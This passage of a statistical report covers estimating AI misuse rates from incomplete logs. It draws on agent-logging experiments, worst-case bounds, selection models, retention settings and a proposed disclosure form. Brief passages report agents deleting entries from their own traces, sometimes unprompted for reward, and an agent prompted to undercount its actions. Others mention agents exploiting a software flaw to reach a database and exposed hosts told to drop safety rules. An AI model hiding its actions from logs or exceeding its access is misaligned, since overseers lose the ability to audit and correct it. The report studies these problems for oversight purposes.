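The first four studies used live agents working through queues of tickets, either in a business's back office or in its computer infrastructure. Theodoro simulated different kinds of loss on the resulting logs and repeated the estimate many times. Four problems reduced coverage without any reliable sign in the output:

| Problem | Coverage with the problem | Coverage without it |
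|---|---|---|
| Inexact matching, back office | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Inexact matching, infrastructure | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| An action route that no log itemises | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Loss that depends on the action | 18.7% | 95.2% |
| Loss in blocks of 12 actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |

**Inexact matching.** The first two studies matched records by what each action did instead of by an ID. Suppose an agent sends the same email twice, and the trace keeps only the first while the gateway log keeps only the second. Matching by effect counts these two actions as one that appears in both logs. This false overlap looks like dependence between the logs and distorts the estimate. Scammers who send one message from many accounts could cause the same problem if an analyst matched cases by their text.

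The back-office test passed at first, with coverage of 94.0%, but fell below the pass mark when Theodoro repeated it with 30 new sets of random losses. IDs also have to be reliable to help. Coverage was 9% when 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicates, and zero when 5% were forgeries.

False matches can also make an estimate too high, as Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They examined the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In a sample of 1,000 files, the compiled code showed 74,660 cases where a file used a definition or result from another file. A simple text search found 14,704 apparent cases, but only 12,025 were real. Treating the two sources as overlapping lists gives 74,660 × 14,704 ÷ 12,025, or about 91,300. This is 22% too high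 because the false matches make one list longer without adding to the overlap.

Takamatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this error follows arithmetically from using the complete list as one of the two lists. The 95% interval, 90,654 to 91,930, is more worrying for an analyst. It was very narrow because there were so many records, but it was far from the true number.

**Batched actions missing from two logs.** In the third study, the agent could use a batch tool to run a script of many operations in one call. The ledger listed each operation, while the trace and the gateway log recorded only the call. The agent took 86% of its actions this way, so those two logs could overlap only on the remaining 14%. The intervals became more than eight times as wide and still missed the true count too often. The estimator reported missing actions in nearly every simulation, but it also did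 so without the batch tool, so those reports could not reveal that the tool was hiding actions.

The fourth study listed every operation in the scripts, but all of a script's lines could go missing from a log together. Coverage was 47%, compared with 95% when the same lines went missing individually. Listing every operation is therefore not enough if a single fault can delete all of a script's lines.

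The method assumes that the final state is equally likely to show an action whether telemetry kept or lost it. Suppose telemetry loses 100 actions and the final state normally shows 60% of actions. The final state should then show 60 of the lost actions, and the estimator would correctly add the 40 missing from both sources. But if telemetry is more likely to lose actions that leave no lasting trace, the final state might show only 50 of the 100. The estimator would then add 50 × 40 ÷ 60, or about 33, when 50 are missing from both.

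In the simulation, coverage fell to 18.7% when the loss rate was a fifth higher for actions that the final state could not show, and the intervals barely widened. When the loss rate for these actions was four-fifths higher, coverage recovered to 91%, but only because the average interval had grown from 39 actions to 1,903.

**Loss in blocks.** A standard interval assumes that each record is lost independently. If a system loses 120 records in ten blocks of 12, there are only ten independent losses, and the number of lost records varies about 3.5 times as much as the interval assumes. The widened interval used in the live test corrected for this in both environments, but it was 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the standard one, and its coverage was slightly below the pass mark in a set of longer sessions.

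Theodoro registered the tests of matching and of the batch tool in advance, but explored the last two problems afterwards. The exact percentages for those two problems also depend on the simulated losses. When loss depended on the action, a second set of random losses gave 25.4% instead of 18.7%. The mechanisms don't depend on these figures and would apply to misuse records too.

### Six questions about misuse logs

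Theodoro derives six conditions from these results. A failed condition does not show up in the estimate, so someone has to check each condition by examining how the logs work. The table states each one as a question about an AI service's misuse records.

| Condition in the agent studies | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | Is there already a complete count, such as billing data, that would make the estimate unnecessary? |
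| Analysts can match records exactly | Does every list carry the same account or request ID, set by software that users cannot alter? |
| At least two logs itemise every route, and no log loses a batch as one | Does each app, API and cloud route put every case on at least two lists, and could one fault or setting remove many cases together? |
| One record is of a different kind | Does at least one list come from a source that would survive a failure of the provider's logging? |
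| That record shows lost actions as often as others | Are unlogged cases as likely to appear on the independent list as logged ones? |
| The interval allows for loss in blocks | Does the margin of error treat whole customers or outages as the units that go missing? |

The first question usually has a different answer for misuse than for actions. Billing data can show that 3% of requests have no log entry, but no counter records how many requests break a policy. A provider may therefore know exactly how many conversations are missing from the logs and still have to estimate how many of them were misuse.

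A reviewer of misuse logs should also check whether people have confirmed the cases on every list. This check was unnecessary in the agent studies because an entry in an agent's log normally corresponds to a real action.

Theodoro provides a program that uses a written map of a system's logs to check some of the conditions, such as whether all the logs for a route pass through the same pipeline. The program cannot check whether the map is accurate, which for an AI provider depends on the quality of the provider's inventory.

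### When a setting removes a whole customer

Retention settings combine several of these problems. If a customer has zero data retention (ZDR), all of its conversations are missing from every list that the provider builds from stored content. The lists therefore miss the same cases, and a single customer may account for thousands of them.

The simulation closest to ZDR gave each agent session its own loss rate, which applied to all three of its logs. Interval coverage was 43% in the back office and 12% in the infrastructure environment. Widening the interval raised coverage only to 50% and 17%, so the fix used for ordinary blocks did not work here. ZDR is more extreme because its loss rate for stored content is 100%. An interval based on variation among customers with records can't account for customers who left none.

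The live outage was a much easier case because it removed one period from the telemetry, and the final state still showed 60% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost. To get similar help with ZDR customers, a provider would need a list that does not depend on its own storage, such as fraud victims' complaints or cases that customers confirm from their own logs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 abusive accounts, half of them unlogged, such complaints gave the correct total only because they covered logged and unlogged accounts equally well. If victims of the unlogged accounts complained half as often, their complaints would identify about 63 of those accounts instead of 125. The estimate would fall from 1,000 to about 750, and no one could detect the error from the lists alone.

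A difference like this is more likely with retention settings than with outages. A crashed relay loses whatever happens to pass through it, but customers choose their retention settings. A scammer who looks for an unlogged route may also be better at hiding from victims. Outside lists also miss attempts that have no victim, such as a request for malware that the model refuses.

The method is better suited to accidental losses, because nobody has chosen which records disappear. If a crash deletes some of a provider's flags, and confirmed user reports reach storage by a separate path, the overlap between the surviving flags and the reports can help estimate how many cases appear in neither. The six questions still apply.

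### One laptop and no adversary

The successful result comes from one rig with one outage per run, so it provides no evidence about how often real deployments lose records or about outages that last for days. All six conditions held at once in the main test, and Theodoro did not remove them one at a time, so the study can't show they would be sufficient elsewhere.

The rig started sessions at different times, which helped the method. Later tasks often overwrote earlier work, so the final state showed only 44% of the actions in the first fifth of a session but 81% of those in the last fifth. An outage therefore hit some sessions near the beginning and others near the end, and these differences largely evened out. The final state showed 59.6% of the actions that telemetry had lost and 60.4% of the rest. If all the sessions had started together, one outage could have removed mainly early actions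 and made the estimate much too low.

The runs were not fully independent either. Each replayed 24 sessions from one of three pools of 72, so the same sessions appeared in many runs. Theodoro's best estimate of this dependence reduces the lower bound of the confidence interval for coverage from 94.4% to 91.5%, which would still pass. But the dependence could be strong enough to push the lower bound below 90%, and finding out would require runs that share no sessions.

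Replaying sessions also meant agents couldn't react to what happened. A live agent might repeat a call after losing a reply, which would create more actions that look alike and make matching harder.

The live test differs most from misuse in that nobody in it tried to hide anything. In the fourth study, a prompt told the agent how its actions would be counted and asked it to make the count too low, but Theodoro calls this adversary weak because the prompt didn't name the batch tool as a way to do this. In other research that Theodoro cites, agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked, and sometimes without being asked when this increased their reward. Theodoro proposes a further study in which the actions missing from the logs are also the ones that tend not to show in the final state. That would more closely test how the method performs when people choose a route because it leaves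 no record.

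## Setting limits for traffic that leaves no record

Configuration C serves 10 million of the hypothetical provider's 100 million monthly conversations and keeps no record of them, so an analyst has nothing to sample and no lists to compare. The analyst can still calculate how much these conversations could change the overall misuse rate, and how much each added assumption would narrow the range of possible rates.

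### The widest limits

Suppose the provider knows that A and B contain 120,000 cases between them. If C contains no misuse, the overall rate is 120,000 in 100 million, or 0.12%. If every conversation in C is misuse, there are 10.12 million cases and the rate is 10.12%.

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds of this kind for data with missing outcomes. For a misuse rate, they are:

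lowest rate = recorded share of traffic × rate in recorded traffic

highest rate = lowest rate + unrecorded share of traffic

The gap between the bounds always equals the unrecorded share, here 10 percentage points. Reading more conversations from A and B can't narrow it, but persuading half of C's customers to accept logging would cut it to 5 points. Errors in the estimate of 120,000 cases matter much less. The earlier estimates ranged from about 52,000 to 68,000 cases in A and from 54,000 to 70,000 in B, and using the lowest and highest values moves the bounds only to 0.11% and 10.14%.

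A rate of 10% is implausible, but the bounds are useful because they show what can be established from the records alone. Any narrower range must come from an assumption about C. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) list Manski's bounds among the methods suited to testing their risk model against incident databases.

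### What each assumption buys

The misuse rate in A and B together is 120,000 in 90 million, or 0.133%. Assumptions about C are easiest to state as multiples of that rate.

| Assumption about C's rate | C's rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0.12% to 10.12% |
| At most ten times the rate in A and B | 0% to 1.33% | 0.12% to 0.253% |
| Between one and ten times that rate | 0.133% to 1.33% | 0.133% to 0.253% |
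| Equal to that rate | 0.133% | 0.133% |
| 4.5 times that rate | 0.6% | 0.18% |

Capping C's rate at ten times the rate in the rest of the traffic removes almost all of the uncertainty. The cap is also the assumption that most needs defending, because nothing in A or B supports it. A provider that reports the rate in its logged traffic as its company-wide rate is making the assumption in the fourth row, usually without saying so.

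An analyst who can't defend any particular multiple can instead calculate how bad C would have to be to change a conclusion. Statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. They use it in clinical trials, for instance, to find how badly patients who dropped out would need to have done for a drug's apparent benefit to disappear.

Suppose the provider has promised its board to act if the overall rate reaches 0.25%. That would take 250,000 cases, so C would need 130,000 of them, a rate of 1.3%, or one conversation in 77. This is 9.75 times the rate in A and B. The board can then discuss whether a rate of 1.3% in C is believable, which is easier than working out the actual rate.

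The misuse rate C would need to bring the overall rate to 0.25% depends on how much traffic goes unlogged. If C grew to 20 million conversations and A and B shrank to a total of 80 million, with their combined misuse rate unchanged, C would need a rate of only 0.72%, or 5.4 times the rate in A and B.

We can also calculate a tipping point for a trend. If the rate in A and B had fallen from 0.150% to 0.133% in a year, a rise in C from 0.60% to 0.75% would have left the overall rate unchanged.

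### Shifting the unseen group's rate

A pattern-mixture model formalizes this reasoning. The analyst divides traffic by whether records exist, estimates the misuse rate where they do, and assumes that the rate elsewhere differs by a stated amount. Analysts usually multiply the odds of misuse rather than the rate, because multiplying the rate can produce a figure above 100%. For behaviour as rare as misuse, the two methods give almost the same result.

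An analyst can also express the shift as a probability distribution instead of a single number. If the analyst thinks C's rate is most likely about three times the rest, with a 95% probability that the multiple is between 1 and 9, the central estimate of the overall rate is 0.16%, with a range from 0.133% to 0.24%. The width of this range comes almost entirely from the analyst's opinion about C, even though it looks like an ordinary confidence interval. Another analyst who put the multiple between 3 and 27 would get a range from 0.16% to 0.48% with the same records.

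The analyst can also apply different shifts to different parts of C, which helps when customers there have little in common.

### Whether unlogged customers misuse more or less

Some people would put the multiple below one. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) are mostly businesses that have signed a contract, and some providers approve them individually. These customers have more to lose from a ban than someone with a free account. Anthropic notes that large companies have long monitored their own staff for insider risk. A bank's employees may therefore be less likely to attempt fraud through the bank's AI account than the general public is through a consumer app.

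This is a good argument about the customers, but someone else may be sending the requests. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes several attackers who used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. One person targeted European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

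Vetting the owner of a key does not prevent misuse by someone who steals it. If a thief's automated agents hold 50,000 conversations through one stolen key, those conversations alone give C a misuse rate of 0.5%.

There is less evidence that abusers seek out unlogged routes. The thieves Anthropic describes searched public code, mobile apps and software containers for exposed keys and apparently took what they found. If thieves choose keys without regard to retention, misuse of C through stolen keys should be roughly proportional to the number of its keys that leak, which would make C no worse than other business traffic. But thieves may go undetected for longer in C. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and a provider that keeps no history can't easily do that.

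Vetting also weakens when a customer builds a product for others. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page lets certain products built on Claude extend ZDR to their own eligible business customers. The product's developer then stands between the AI company and the people using the model.

Both arguments may be right about different parts of C. Suppose 8 million of its conversations come from closely supervised companies with half the misuse rate of A and B, and the other 2 million come through resold access and leaked keys, with 20 times the rate of A and B. The first group contributes about 5,300 cases and the second about 53,300. C's overall rate is then 0.59%, even though four-fifths of its traffic has a lower misuse rate than A and B. The vetting argument therefore supports a low multiple only for traffic that the vetted company controls, and an analyst should be reluctant to assume a multiple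 below one for C as a whole.

### Heckman's selection model

With a selection model, analysts try to estimate the difference between logged and unlogged traffic instead of assuming it. James Heckman published the best-known version in 1979 to address a similar gap in economic data. Economists could observe wages only for people who had jobs, and those people might differ from everyone else in ways that no survey recorded.

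The model has one equation for whether a record exists and another for the outcome. Each has a part that known characteristics explain and a part that they don't. If the unexplained parts are correlated, the recorded cases give a biased picture, and the model corrects for it:

average among records = average predicted from known characteristics + ρ × σ × λ

Here ρ is the correlation between the two unexplained parts, σ is the spread of the unexplained part of the outcome, and λ is a term that grows as a record becomes less likely. If abusers avoid logging, ρ is negative and the average among recorded cases is too low. For a yes-or-no outcome such as misuse, analysts use a version with the same logic.

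To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs an outside variable that affects whether traffic is logged and has no other connection with misuse. Suppose a provider's northern sales office takes months to approve a request to turn off logging, while its southern office takes days, so 10% of northern traffic is unlogged, compared with 40% of southern traffic. Among logged conversations, the misuse rate is 0.17% in the north and 0.12% in the south.

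Recorded misuse is therefore 0.153% of all northern traffic (0.9 × 0.17%) and 0.072% of all southern traffic (0.6 × 0.12%). If the two regions are alike apart from the delay, the difference of 0.081 percentage points must come from the 30% of traffic that a slow office keeps logged and a quick one does not. The misuse rate in that traffic is 0.081 ÷ 0.30, or 0.27%, more than twice the rate in the south's logs.

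Neither office has any data on the 10% of traffic that goes unlogged even in the north. Heckman's model fills this gap with the assumption that the unexplained parts follow a bell curve, which gives a misuse rate of about 0.5% for that 10% and about 0.2% overall. Without that assumption, the analyst can only bound the overall rate between 0.153% and 10.153%.

The estimate also fails if the regions differ in some other way. For example, if southern customers misuse the model less, the same figures could arise even with logged and unlogged traffic identical within each region. Without an outside variable, the software may still produce a value for ρ, but that value depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A slightly different shape can give a very different correction, and nothing in the records shows which is right.

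### Ways to get data about C

In 1946, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau proposed a way to account for people who did not reply to mail surveys. Interviewers would visit a random sample of them, and each interview would be weighted to represent several people. Each answer costs more to collect this way than by mail, but researchers can then estimate the missing answers from data instead of making assumptions about them.

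A provider can't read conversations that no longer exist, so it would have to choose its subset in advance. Suppose it keeps and reads 20,000 of C's next 10 million conversations, chosen at random. At a true rate of 0.6%, readers would find about 120 cases, and the 95% interval for C would run from 0.49% to 0.71%. If the figure for A and B is correct, the overall rate would be between 0.169% and 0.191%. Keeping one in 500 of C's conversations would shrink the range for the overall rate from 10 percentage points to about 0.02.

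Customers could refuse random sampling, and those hiding misuse have the most reason to. If customers with a tenth of C's traffic refused, 1% of the provider's total traffic would remain unknown, and the worst-case bounds would again be one percentage point apart. A provider could make sampling a condition of its no-logging contracts, but a law firm may be unable to hand over even one privileged conversation.

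An audit of volunteers is easier to arrange but much less informative. Suppose customers with 3 million of C's conversations agree to one, and readers find misuse in 0.1% of those conversations. The other 7 million could have any rate of misuse, so the overall rate is between 0.123% and 7.12%. The provider could learn more by offering each customer a discount of random size for joining. The discount would act as the outside variable in a selection model, because it affects who joins but is unrelated to who misuses the AI.

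The provider could also store only the number of flagged conversations, without their content. Its automatic check flags 48,000 of C's 60,000 real cases and 4,970 innocent conversations. An analyst who had only the monthly total, 52,970, could correct for the check's known error rates and recover C's true rate of 0.60%. If the check caught only half of the misuse in C and the analyst still assumed 80%, the estimate would be 0.37% for C and 0.157% overall, compared with a true overall rate of 0.18%. This error is meaningful but small compared with the worst-case bounds.

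Customers who keep their own logs could produce better counts, because their staff can read the conversations. According to Pogorelec, security teams can feed the case files from Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) into their existing monitoring software, so counting them should take little extra work. Each customer could report four numbers a month: conversations, case files, case files that staff confirmed as misuse, and misuse cases found in a random sample of unflagged conversations. The last number is needed to estimate how much misuse the monitoring missed.

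Such counts would need careful definitions. EFS looks for serious misuse, so its total would leave out many ordinary breaches of policy. But it would include cases where AI agents exceed their users' intentions, as when an agent exploits a software flaw to get into a database. An analyst would have to count these cases separately from misuse by people because they are failures of the model.

Customers also have an incentive to report low numbers. OpenAI says it can use the signals from its own version, Private Safety Processing, to decide whether enforcement is necessary. A company that thinks it could lose access over a high count may be slow to confirm cases. An independent body could collect the numbers and pass on only the total, with occasional checks of randomly chosen customers to discourage false reports.

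### The Fable 5 period as an experiment

When a provider changes its retention rules, it may temporarily keep logs for customers who usually have none, so no one has to set up a study to observe them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 had this effect from 9 June 2026 until 1 September, when the company announced that eligible customers could return to zero data retention (ZDR).

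In principle, Anthropic could have learned the misuse rate among former ZDR customers. For about twelve weeks, it had conversations from some of them that it could sample. According to Anthropic's retention page, approved staff may read conversations through a controlled route, for example after a flag. It is less clear whether they could have used that route to read a random sample for measurement, but an automatic system could have labelled one.

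The second question is whether retention changes behaviour. Consumer plans make a natural comparison group, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Suppose real-time classifiers had flagged 400 requests per million from ZDR organisations before June and 240 per million on Fable afterwards, while the consumer figure fell from 500 to 450. If the ZDR organisations had followed the consumer trend, their figure would have fallen by a tenth, to 360, so 240 is a third lower than expected. For the period before June, this difference-in-differences calculation requires only counts of flags, which Anthropic may or may not have kept.

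A fall of a third could mean that users behaved better or that the worst ones had left. Customers could keep ZDR by staying with Anthropic's older models or moving to OpenAI. Retention settings applied to single workspaces, so a team with something to hide could also stay with an older model while its colleagues moved to Fable.

Many of those who avoided models that retained data had innocent reasons. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model while lawyers reviewed how Anthropic handled data. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the new models.

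The bias could go in either direction. Suppose the provider imposes logging on C's traffic, which includes 60,000 cases of misuse and 9.94 million innocent conversations. If 90% of the misuse and half of the innocent use leave, the rate in the new logs is 0.12%, a fifth of the true 0.6%. If instead 80% of the innocent use leaves because banks and hospitals can't accept the terms, while thieves with stolen keys stay, the rate is 2.9%. An analyst who saw only the new logs could not tell which had happened. Tracking how much traffic each customer moved elsewhere would help, since billing records cover the older models too.

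Other changes coincided with the new rule. Fable 5 was more capable than its predecessors and had new safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Anthropic could block queries about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry and route them to the older Opus 4.8, which the company said happened in under 5% of sessions. Fewer successful attacks on Fable could reflect the safeguards rather than the retention rule. The comparison group also changed, because Fable was free on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans only until 22 June and then required usage credits. AWS also temporarily withdrew the model within days of its launch.

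The end of the period is at least as hard to interpret as the beginning. Fable 5.1 appeared on 31 August, a day before the announcement about ZDR. Only eligible organisations could return to ZDR, so the customers whose traffic again went unrecorded were a selected group. Anthropic also reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

Neither the EFS announcement nor Anthropic's retention pages give a misuse rate for these months. The announcement mentions "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but gives no numbers or breakdown by customer type. The nearest thing to a published result is in the September threat report, where Anthropic states that none of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or the related Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

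That is weak evidence of a low rate. Fable was available for less than a third of the period, and the report covers only selected notable cases. Anthropic points to the safeguards that limit harmful cyber tasks on these models. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models with fewer restrictions. The finding fits a low rate of misuse among former ZDR customers, but we would see the same result if those inclined to misuse had stayed on older models without logs.

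Much of the data needed for a better answer is probably gone, because under the 30-day limit the last unflagged conversations from August would have been deleted by the end of September. Customers who are not eligible for ZDR still use Fable under the standard rule, so Anthropic could sample their traffic now.

Anthropic is introducing EFS in phases, so it could choose at random which eligible customers switch first and use those still waiting as a comparison group. Both groups would have the same model and prices. Customers could still leave, but the random order would let the analyst measure how many left because of the switch.

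### Models that no provider can see

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it without a provider. The invented provider's rate excludes this traffic because it covers only that provider's own services, but the traffic counts toward a national or worldwide rate. It also affects how to interpret a provider's trend, since stricter rules on a hosted service may push some misuse onto private machines without reducing the total.

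SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search, conducted with the internet-scanning company Censys, for such machines. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries that were reachable from the public internet and ran Ollama, a program for running language models locally. At least 201 had standard instructions that told the model to drop its safety rules.

The scan found such instructions on 201 of 175,108 hosts, or 0.11%. This is a minimum for the share of hosts with these instructions, because the scan could detect only those that a host revealed. It isn't a rate of misuse, because the scan didn't measure what anyone asked the models to do. Some people may use these instructions for harmless purposes, such as writing a crime novel, and scammers may use hosts with ordinary instructions.

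The share also depends heavily on the denominator. More than a third of the hosts appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. If all 201 belonged to that core, they would make up 0.9% of it. An observation is a successful scan, so even a host that appeared hundreds of times may have answered no requests.

Exposed hosts are an unrepresentative sample of privately run models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A careful criminal has no reason to change that setting and so would never appear in the scan. But strangers can use an exposed host for free and without monitoring. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier survey, called the known cases of such use "anecdotal".

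Retellings of the scan can blur the distinction between exposure and misuse. An account on LexisNexis refers to "potentially illicit use cases". The OECD's incident monitor classified its entry *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* as an incident with realised harm, and the entry's AI-generated summary describes hackers as exploiting thousands of models for crimes such as scams. An analyst who applied a multiplier to the monitor's list would be scaling up an entry based on a measurement of open ports.

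In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the supply of models instead. Starting from a small set of models they had already labelled, they traced how models on the sharing site Hugging Face derive from one another and from datasets. They identified 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored, meaning that they lack proper safeguards against harmful content. They tested a random 84 of these and confirmed that all were uncensored. By the same rule that limits a rate when a sample contains no cases, at most about 3.6% of the 11,598 are likely to be mislabelled.

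The count of models is therefore fairly reliable, but the number of downloads is a poor measure of misuse. The most popular model on the list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads. It is a general-purpose base model that its developer released without moderation, and people download it for many kinds of ordinary work. One download may also lead to no conversations or to millions.

Lin and colleagues get closer to actual use by looking at applications. Of 188 AI applications they identified through online directories, 52 were websites running on uncensored models. They also found 32 related listings on three underground forums. This shows that people build services on these models and that criminals discuss them. The 28% share doesn't generalize to all AI applications, because it depends on which directories the researchers searched and how they picked applications from them.

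It is also unclear which policy such use would break. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play among malicious services, although some providers may permit it for adults. People who run a model at home have often agreed only to its licence. The researchers found that at least 25.5% of the uncensored models behind these applications were used in violation of their licences, but a violation may concern commercial terms and harm nobody. To include private models in a wider rate, an analyst would have to choose one policy and apply it to everyone.

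Even Manski's bounds require knowing how much traffic goes unrecorded, which nobody measures for private machines. Suppose the rate across all hosted services were 0.18%. If private models handled 1% of all conversations, the combined rate would lie between 0.178% and 1.18%. If they handled 20%, it would lie between 0.144% and 20.1%. Researchers could narrow the range by surveying how much people use local models. They could also learn about one kind of abuse by setting up open decoy hosts and reading what strangers send, but this would not show what owners do on their own closed machines.

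## Reporting a misuse rate so that others can judge it

Readers can't tell whether a published misuse rate comes from a careful sample or a rough guess unless the provider explains how it got the figure. AI companies currently publish far less than a rate and the method behind it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated on 4 May 2026, lists its detection methods and the penalties it can impose but gives no counts. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, but not the total number of accounts. Neither company's transparency page gives the share of traffic that leaves a record.

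### How health agencies report estimates

UN agencies and universities also often use statistical models to publish health estimates for countries that have no data. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma (2016), in *Improving reporting of health estimates*, looked at 35 health indicators that the World Health Organization (WHO) was tracking. For more than half of them, fewer than 75% of countries had data, and for four indicators fewer than 40% did.

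In 2016, an expert group convened by the WHO published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), a checklist of 18 items that researchers should include with any health estimate. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, researchers have to define the indicator, population and period, explain how they found their data and what they excluded, and say how others can get the computer code. GATHER also covers the uncertainty of the estimates and why new estimates differ from earlier ones.

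Checklists of this kind can make reports more complete. Marušić and Campbell (2016), in *Reporting guidelines in global health research*, say that trial reports became more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, a similar checklist for medical trials. But a complete report can still contain a bad estimate. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* warns that following GATHER does not indicate quality, only that readers have the key information they need. An AI company could likewise fill in every item and still rely on a poor classifier, although readers would have a chance of noticing.

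The closest equivalent for AI is Tomar's disclosure standard for fairness audits, which has nine fields. Auditors state how many records they had and whether records went missing at random or mostly from particular groups. They also publish a baseline for each rate. Tomar shows why a baseline matters, using a method meant to make a model fairer. When the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, results worsened for combined groups, such as women of one race, in 94.2% of cases. Among the settings an auditor would accept, the figure was 61.7%. Rerunning an ordinary model with a different random seed gave 55.0%, so the 6.7-point difference could be chance.

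### A reporting form

The form below adapts these standards to AI misuse. "New" marks a proposal that has no direct counterpart in GATHER or Tomar's standard.

| Item | What the provider states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and unit | The policy and its version; whether the rate counts requests, conversations or accounts | GATHER, adapted |
| Population | The products, regions and dates covered, and anything left out | GATHER, adapted |
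| Coverage | For each configuration, its share of traffic, what leaves a record and why records are missing | Tomar, adapted; traffic shares are new |
| Checks | Which checks ran on each configuration, with their versions | New |
| Error rates | Detection and false-alarm rates, and where the provider measured them | GATHER, adapted |
| Sampling | How many units people or models labelled, and how the provider chose them | GATHER, adapted |
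| Estimate | The rate with its interval, and which kinds of error the interval covers | GATHER, adapted |
| Range | The lowest and highest rates under each stated assumption about unrecorded traffic | New; GATHER requires a discussion of limitations |
| Changes | A dated log of changes to policies, checks and retention | New; GATHER requires reasons for changed estimates |

Publishing the size of a gap in the data has a legal precedent. Tomar notes that New York City requires published bias audits of automated hiring tools to include the number of people whose demographic category is unknown. An AI company would be doing something similar if it stated how much of its traffic leaves no record.

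Here is the example provider's form for October. Staff have read every flagged conversation in A and B, and a random sample of the unflagged ones in A.

| Item | Entry for October |
|---|---|
| Policy and unit | Usage policy of 1 January; conversations |
| Population | All 100 million conversations that the provider served |
| Coverage | A: 60% of traffic, keeps every conversation. B: 30%, keeps flagged conversations only. C: 10%, keeps nothing under its contracts |
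| Checks | The same classifier version throughout; staff read all flags in A and B |
| Error rates | Detection rate 80% (69% to 89%) and false-alarm rate 0.05%, both measured in A. B assumed to be the same. Staff errors not measured |
| Sampling | 50,000 random unflagged conversations from A, of which ten were misuse; none from B or C |
| Estimate | A: 0.10% (0.09% to 0.12%). B: 0.20% (0.18% to 0.23%). A and B together: 0.13% (0.12% to 0.16%) |
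| Range | All traffic: 0.11% to 10.14% with no assumption about C; 0.12% to 0.30% if C's rate is one to ten times that of A and B |
| Changes | None in October; new classifier planned for November |

The form would replace the one-line statement "In October, we confirmed 96,000 violations of our usage policy." That statement is correct, but a reader who divided that count by the total traffic would get 0.096%, which is below the form's lowest rate for all traffic (0.11%).

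A reader can also use the form to find the weakest parts of the estimate. The ten cases in the sample determine the ranges for both A and B, because the provider uses A's detection rate for B. If ten is unusually low by chance, both estimates are too low, and the errors add up instead of partly cancelling out. The entry on staff errors is more worrying, because mislabelling one innocent conversation in 5,000 would add about ten false cases to the ten real ones in the sample, and about 12,000 cases to the estimate for A.

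### Companies that look hardest can appear worst

A company may object that an honest report would make it look worse than competitors that check less. This is a good argument against comparing raw counts. Suppose two companies each serve 100 million conversations, with a true misuse rate of 0.18%. One keeps records of all its traffic and catches 80% of misuse, so it confirms 144,000 cases. The other keeps records of a random half and catches 40% of the misuse there, so it confirms 36,000, which makes the more careful company appear to have four times as much misuse.

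If both companies filled in the form and had people read a large enough sample, the first would report a rate close to 0.18%. The second would report a range from about 0.09% to 50.09% unless it made an assumption about its unrecorded half. Readers could then see that the smaller count came from weaker monitoring.

News stories might still quote the 144,000, and lawyers could use a detailed report in court. A company that publishes voluntarily takes these risks while its competitors publish nothing. Common rules would remove most of this disadvantage, but only if they standardized what companies count. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two public databases of AI incidents and found only six fields in common. These include the date and the system's developer, but none measures how much people used the system.

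### What abusers could learn from the form

Publishing coverage could also show abusers where logging is off. OpenAI's and AWS's documentation already explains which arrangements store prompts, and a scammer can read that without knowing what share of traffic each arrangement carries. Other entries would be more useful to an attacker. If a company published that its classifier catches 90% of fraud in English but 40% in another language, scammers would know which language to use.

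The provider could publish combined figures instead. For example, it could say what share of its traffic leaves no record, such as 10%, without naming the products or customers involved. That figure is enough for readers to work out the worst-case range. The provider could also publish one detection rate for all languages and give the breakdown only to an auditor.

Combined figures make the estimate harder to check. If the provider merged A and B into "90% of traffic leaves some record", readers would not know that B keeps only flagged conversations or that the detection rate used for B comes from A. The provider could publish the full table a few months late, when some details would be out of date, but a weakness in a classifier may last longer.

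The form could also lead companies to keep more private conversations to make their estimates look better. It doesn't require this, and a provider with many law firms or hospitals among its customers can report a wide range and explain why. Still, an upper bound of 10.14% looks bad, and managers might press customers to accept logging. Storing daily counts of flags, without the content of conversations, would narrow the range with less loss of privacy.

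Even the sample from A means that staff read 50,000 unflagged conversations. A language model could label most of them while people check a smaller share, but the provider would then need to measure the model's errors too. Privacy can also limit how much detail the provider publishes. If only three companies used one configuration, a high rate there would cast suspicion on all three, so the provider should merge small configurations before publishing.

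### Comparing one period with another

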